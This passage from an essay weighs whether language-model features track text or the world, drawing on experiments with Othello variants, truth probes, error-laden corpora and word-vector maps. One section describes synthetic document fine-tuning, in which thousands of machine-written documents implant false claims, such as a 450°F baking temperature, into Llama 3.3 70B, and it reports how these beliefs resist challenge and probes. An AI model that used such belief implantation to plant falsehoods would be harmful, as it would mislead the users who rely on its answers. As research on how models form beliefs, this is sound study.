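One plausible explanation is that shortest routes contain many regularities that a model can learn without a map. For example, a driver who has been heading north-east towards a distant destination will probably continue in that direction. In a random walk, earlier turns help to predict the next one mainly because they show where the driver is now. Random turns therefore weaken the simpler cues and leave the latent variable, location, as the best guide, just as random coins leave the coin as the best guide.

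Even the network trained on random walks didn't recover a coherent map. It scored only 0.50 on treating different routes to the same place alike, and a map researchers reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets. Training can fail to recover a latent variable fully even when the corpus favours it.

### How often two possibilities have to matter

The CoinRun experiments varied how often two cues were separated. Chawla and colleagues did something comparable for token prediction by changing the rules of Othello so that the same list of moves could produce two different boards. They trained networks on equal numbers of games played under each set of rules, without labelling which rules a game followed.

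In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The rules for which moves are legal are otherwise the same, so many sequences could come from either game for a long time. After such a sequence, the best predictor calculates the legal moves on both boards and weights them by how probable each game is:

P(move) = P(game 1 | moves so far) · P(move | board 1) + P(game 2 | moves so far) · P(move | board 2)

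A single board isn't enough for this, because the two boards can allow different moves. The trained network kept information about both. Its codes for the two games were nearly the same for squares where the games rarely disagree and differed most for squares where they often disagree. In the last layer, the probability of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in how different the codes were. This fits Dalla Riva's result about what is lost by merging states.

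The other variant removes trapped discs from the board and allows many more moves. A random game under its rules soon contains a move that would be illegal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million training games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to be legal under both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A long sequence that fits both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, so ignoring the other board barely worsens the network's predictions.

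The network largely ignored the variant's board on sequences that fitted both games. Probes could read that board accurately from the network in the variant's own random games, but their accuracy fell to about 67% on the shared sequences, where probes for the ordinary board reached about 99%. Pushing the network's early activations towards the variant raised accuracy for the variant's board from about 67% to about 77%, so the network could compute that board from these moves better than it normally did.

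This result clarifies that training keeps a latent variable only if the variable improves predictions often enough in the kind of passage where the network would use it, and by more than simpler cues already do. It isn't enough that the variable is useful somewhere in the corpus or that the network can compute it. Random games and random walks meet the condition because they often produce situations in which familiar sequences are a poor guide. Shortest routes and undisturbed orbits meet it much less well, since a network can predict nearly all of them without knowing the street map or the force.

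## Evidence from cases where text and world diverge

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but text about the world can be false. Researchers sometimes make text false on purpose to see how a network responds, and its features often match the text rather than the world.

Defenders of the text-only view take this as a sign that training kept the features for tracking text. Those who favor world-tracking can compare the network to the frog that snaps at a pellet. On this *misrepresentation reading*, a feature that marks a false claim as true still has the function of tracking the facts, but is failing at it.

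This reading depends on the conditions in which the feature formed. A frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake because its ancestors lived among flies. If half the specks around them had been equally nourishing pellets, snapping at one would not be a mistake. For a language model, it therefore matters when false text entered the training data. A feature that formed while text was a good guide to the facts can later misrepresent them, but a feature that formed in a corpus full of falsehoods may never have had the function of tracking the facts.

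### True statements near other true statements

Several research groups have found a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training might build this direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat, so recognizing the first falsehood helps a model predict the second.

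They tested the idea on artificial sequences, each with two subjects and their attributes, for example France and Paris, then Churchill and British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that notices a wrong first attribute can stop expecting a correct second one. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

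gain = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain is 0.69 when half the sequences are truthful, 0.056 when 99% are, 0.008 when 99.9% are, and zero when all are. If the predictor ignores the first pair, this gain equals the penalty in Dalla Riva's theorem for a code that merges truthful sequences with random ones.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects, with ρ at 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the attributes and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a wrong first one. A linear probe could separate truthful sequences from random ones only after about 7,500 batches. Around then, the model also became less confident of the correct attribute in the random sequences.

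The researchers worked out how the feature arises in a simplified version of the network. The network compares the attribute in its input with the one it has memorized. If they match, the two largely cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length, which strengthens the remaining prediction. If they don't match, the leftover components take up part of that length, so the prediction is weaker.

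One can test the hypothesis by removing the pattern that makes the feature useful. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed all the false sequences from the training data, the feature didn't form in a network that could learn which earlier tokens to use. That network probably learned to ignore the first pair, which no longer helped. But the feature still formed in the simplified network, which had to average over all the tokens. The feature couldn't have lowered the loss by separating true from false, because the training data contained nothing false. In Sober's terms, there was selection of a truth feature without selection for telling truth from falsehood.

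A closer test, which none of their runs includes, would keep the false statements but make the truth of each attribute independent of the other's. If the loss argument is right, the feature would not lower the loss in that case, because a false first attribute would give no information about whether the second was true. The result from the simplified network suggests that the feature could still appear as a by-product, so an experimenter would also have to check whether it affected the predictions.

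The evidence that real text has this pattern is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened (negative), or something in between. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were negative, and two negative events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how the article presents an event. An article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings would have two negative events even though it contains no false statements.

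Trained models provided better support. Llama-3-8B gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability when the two sentences before it were false than when they were true. Pushing its activations in the "true" direction raised the probability again, so the direction affects later computation and counts as a feature. In Pythia-6.9B, another language model, a probe's score for detecting a false context rose from 0.67 at training step 10,000 to 0.83 at the end of training (0.5 is chance). Over the same period, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 55% to 88%.

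The truth feature in the Llama experiment separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy, so the model's false answers don't show that the feature misrepresented them. According to the hypothesis, the model continued with falsehoods because it had represented the earlier ones as false. Its output followed the text in its context, while the feature reflected what the model had learned from its training corpus.

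It is less clear what the feature learned to mark as true, because in the artificial data the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. A defender of the text-only view can say that the feature tracks agreement with common pairings. A defender of world-tracking can reply that, outside the experiment, a pairing is usually common because writers know the facts, so a feature that marks a popular misconception as true misrepresents it.

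An experiment could at least separate the most common answer from the answer that well-informed writers give. In the corpus where 60% of the sentences about Australia's capital name Sydney and 40% name Canberra, the writers who name Canberra could be right about every other capital, while those who name Sydney are right about half of them and otherwise give one familiar wrong answer. Using a writer's answer about Australia to predict their answer about the next capital would then lower the loss from 0.61 to 0.42. If the truth feature learned to group "Canberra" with the other correct answers, it would be tracking something better than popularity. This wouldn't refute the text-only view, because the feature would still be tracking which statements tend to come from the same writers.

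### Errors that agree with one another

If the careless writers were wrong about every capital and always gave the same wrong answers, the corpus would contain two equally orderly accounts of the world's capitals and nothing to show which was true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created such a conflict with mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained network gave to the correct solution:

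share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the errors the generator could produce]

A network that only reproduced the corpus frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Three smaller ones scored below 50%, partly because small networks also give probability to solutions that never occurred. When the errors followed a rule, no network preferred the correct solution. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% and were closer to 50% when the two solutions had the same length.

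A more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, is misleading here. It suggested a strong preference for truth in the random-error condition, at 87.4%, because the network had split the remaining probability among many possible errors, making each one improbable.

These results suggest that training favours correct answers when the errors are hard to predict, and not because the answers are correct. Krestnikov is cautious about the mechanism because two experiments meant to show that networks prefer the more compressible answer failed to show it. Krestnikov also has no explanation for one exception to the main pattern, in which a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct answer with 55.6%.

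The misrepresentation reading has little support here. The networks started from random weights, and half of their corpus was wrong throughout training. The text was never a good guide to mathematics, so a network that gives equal probability to both solutions doesn't violate any standard its training established. Most training corpora are much more accurate, and defenders of world-tracking can accept the result as showing what happens without that accuracy.

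### Sources that proved useful

Writers differ in reliability, and a network might learn more from some than from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random strings. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while others contained questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which represented two sources. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, such as one identifying xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag never did, so a document might define "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

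The researchers first fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on these documents. In a second round, they gave it new definitions without questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference. The first round had changed how much the model learned from each source.

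When the tags were unrelated to consistency in the first round, the model treated them alike. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. It adopted definitions more strongly when they had the reliable tag but contradicted those answers than when they had the other tag and agreed with them.

This looks like sensitivity to reliable sources, but "reliable" here means consistent with other documents in the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on documents about integers, which included, for example, a definition of "xyz" as 42 and questions about whether xyz's number was on a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear. Since no fact outside the documents made xyz equal to 42, consistency within the corpus is enough to produce the effect.

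Consistency can still track reliability about the world. If the other documents come from people who looked at the bridges, a source that agrees with them is probably right about the bridges. But suppose the other documents repeat rumours unrelated to the bridges' actual state. An inspector who is always right will agree with them only half the time, while a gossip who repeats the rumours will agree 90% of the time. By the logic of the experiment, the network would learn more from the gossip.

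If the network had first learned from accurate reporters and the rumours came later, its trust in the gossip would be a good candidate for misrepresentation. If the corpus had contained only rumours from the start, the network would have learned correctly which source predicts the rest of the text. Its trust in the gossip could be similar in both cases, and only the training history distinguishes them. We would also need to know whether the earlier reporters had observed the events themselves, since reports copied from one another agree whether or not they are right.

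It is also doubtful that the model has a *feature* for reliability. When the definitions were in their usual word order, the researchers could not tell from probes of the model's activations which tag had introduced the person in a question. They think the gradients may be part of the explanation. After the first round, the update from a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the updates from questions about that person, so learning one helped with the others. The idea of trust is also complicated by how the model answered when asked directly whom a string referred to. It did better on definitions with an entirely new tag than on those with the reliable one, though this advantage disappeared when it was trained on both sets of documents together.

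### Documents that contain false claims

In the experiments described so far, the researchers invented the facts or mixed true and false text from the beginning. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* starts with a model that has already learned from ordinary text, so it is closer to the case of a frog that is given pellets but whose ancestors ate flies. Another model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train the first model on them.

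Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages per claim. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. For example, after training the model on documents that recommended baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

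Most claims passed most of these tests. The model usually kept asserting them when a prompt warned that its training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claims that conflicted with basic science or history held up less well. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that contained it.

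The researchers also looked for a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements of every kind. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and tested each probe on a claim it had not been trained on.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | no |
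| plausible event before then | a golfer turned down a move to a new league | in 2 of 5 cases |
| subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | yes |
| obvious error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a claim as false. The probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used five false claims of this kind, gives a related reason for caution. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject may differ recognizably from a model that met the same claim in ordinary training.

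Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. On the text-only reading, the truth feature tracks what the training text supports, so it is still working properly after the text has changed. The misrepresentation reading is stronger here than it was for Krestnikov's networks, because pre-training built the truth feature on statements about a great many subjects, many from people who had checked them. Documents about one oven temperature don't change why the feature exists. If its function was to separate truth from falsehood before, it still has that function when it marks 450°F as correct.

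Calling the result misrepresentation assumes that pre-training selected the feature for tracking facts. That is the claim in dispute, so the result can't be used as evidence for it.

The obvious errors that resisted fine-tuning all conflict with a great deal of earlier text, so their resistance doesn't show that the network tracks the world. The model easily learned false claims about recent events, and it treated some of them as plausible even before fine-tuning, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising. Resistance therefore depended on what the model had already learned, not on whether a claim was false. This doesn't count against world-tracking either, because a person who had heard no news for a year could be misled in the same way.

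Slocum and colleagues also wrote convincing prompts for each false claim, without changing any weights. The ordinary truth probes again mostly classified the false claims as true, but the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. So the direction these probes found responds partly to the text in the prompt, not only to what the model has learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting and training by training a model on documents that followed a prompt listing the false claim. The model held to the claims better than with a prompt alone but abandoned them under repeated challenge, unlike claims learned from ordinary synthetic documents. However, the ordinary method used 10,000 documents per claim, while the combined method used only 200 to 500.

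These prompts presented the claims as facts. A more informative experiment would put the same false claim in a news report and in an obvious work of fiction. A feature that tracks what the current text treats as true should change in both, because a novel's characters act on the novel's facts. A feature that tracks what is actually true should change after the report but much less after the novel, because the report is better evidence about the world. The second pattern would count against the view that the feature tracks only the current document. A defender of the text-only view could still say that the feature tracks what other documents are likely to contain, because novels are a poor guide to that.

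### Maps made from word counts

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. This result may not show that the models know geography. Two years earlier, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had found that the language models it tested encoded little more geographical information than word2vec, a much simpler program that learns only from which words occur near each other.

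Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such counts can produce a map. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be how often two words occur, and Pᵢⱼ how often they occur together. Programs like word2vec learn from a score close to

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero when the words occur together as often as chance would predict. They give each word a vector, and the vectors reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of scores. Suppose each season's name scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −0.6 with the opposite season. The two strongest patterns in this table then give these positions:

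| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.89 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 0.89 |
| summer | −0.89 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.89 |

The program places the seasons around a circle in the right order without being given a calendar. It can do this because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove that this works for any number of evenly spaced words, and find that the names of months in Wikipedia fit the pattern well. Historical years form a curved line in the same way, and if nearby places occur together more often than distant ones, a linear probe can recover their positions. The predicted shapes for months and years also match the activations of large language models, which shows that counts *could* have produced them there.

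The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned two months and trained the word vectors again. The months still formed a circle, as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. The researchers explain that the time of year affects many other words as well. "January" occurs near words for snow and "July" near words for beaches, so these words can place the months relative to one another even if no sentence mentions two months. A vector with few dimensions has room only for the strongest patterns, and a pattern shared by so many words hardly changes when one set of sentences is removed.

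Retraining of this kind can separate a surface cue from a hidden variable. The time of year reflected in many different words was enough to produce the circle, even without the months appearing together. Word counts can carry information about a hidden variable, and a program that learns only from counts can recover it, so the result doesn't support a simple contrast between "mere word counts" and hidden variables.

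Word vectors show what information text statistics can produce, but not what a language model does with it. *More than Correlation* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that shifting a city's represented coordinates affected language models' answers. In one model, probes for location improved until about the 12th of 24 layers, so the layers up to that point seem to add to or reorganize the information from the first word vectors.

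Researchers could apply Williams's test of rival correspondences to maps by choosing places whose distance on the ground differs from their distance in text. London and New York are mentioned together more often than their separation would suggest, while two towns on opposite sides of a closed border may rarely be. If the network placed London too near New York, and correcting its position made the predictions worse, the network would be relying on the pattern of words. It would be relying on something closer to real geography if it placed the border towns close together and separating them made the predictions worse. But it could have learned that geography from other text, such as descriptions of the border, so this result would also fit a text-only view that allows for latent variables.

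Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A network trained on enough such text could form map features by the same process that produces them for France. Since Middle-earth doesn't exist, training could only have kept those features because they track the layout the author imagined, or the text that reflects it. A defender of world-tracking can accept this and still say that the features for French towns have a different history, since people write about Lyon and Grenoble together partly because the two are close.
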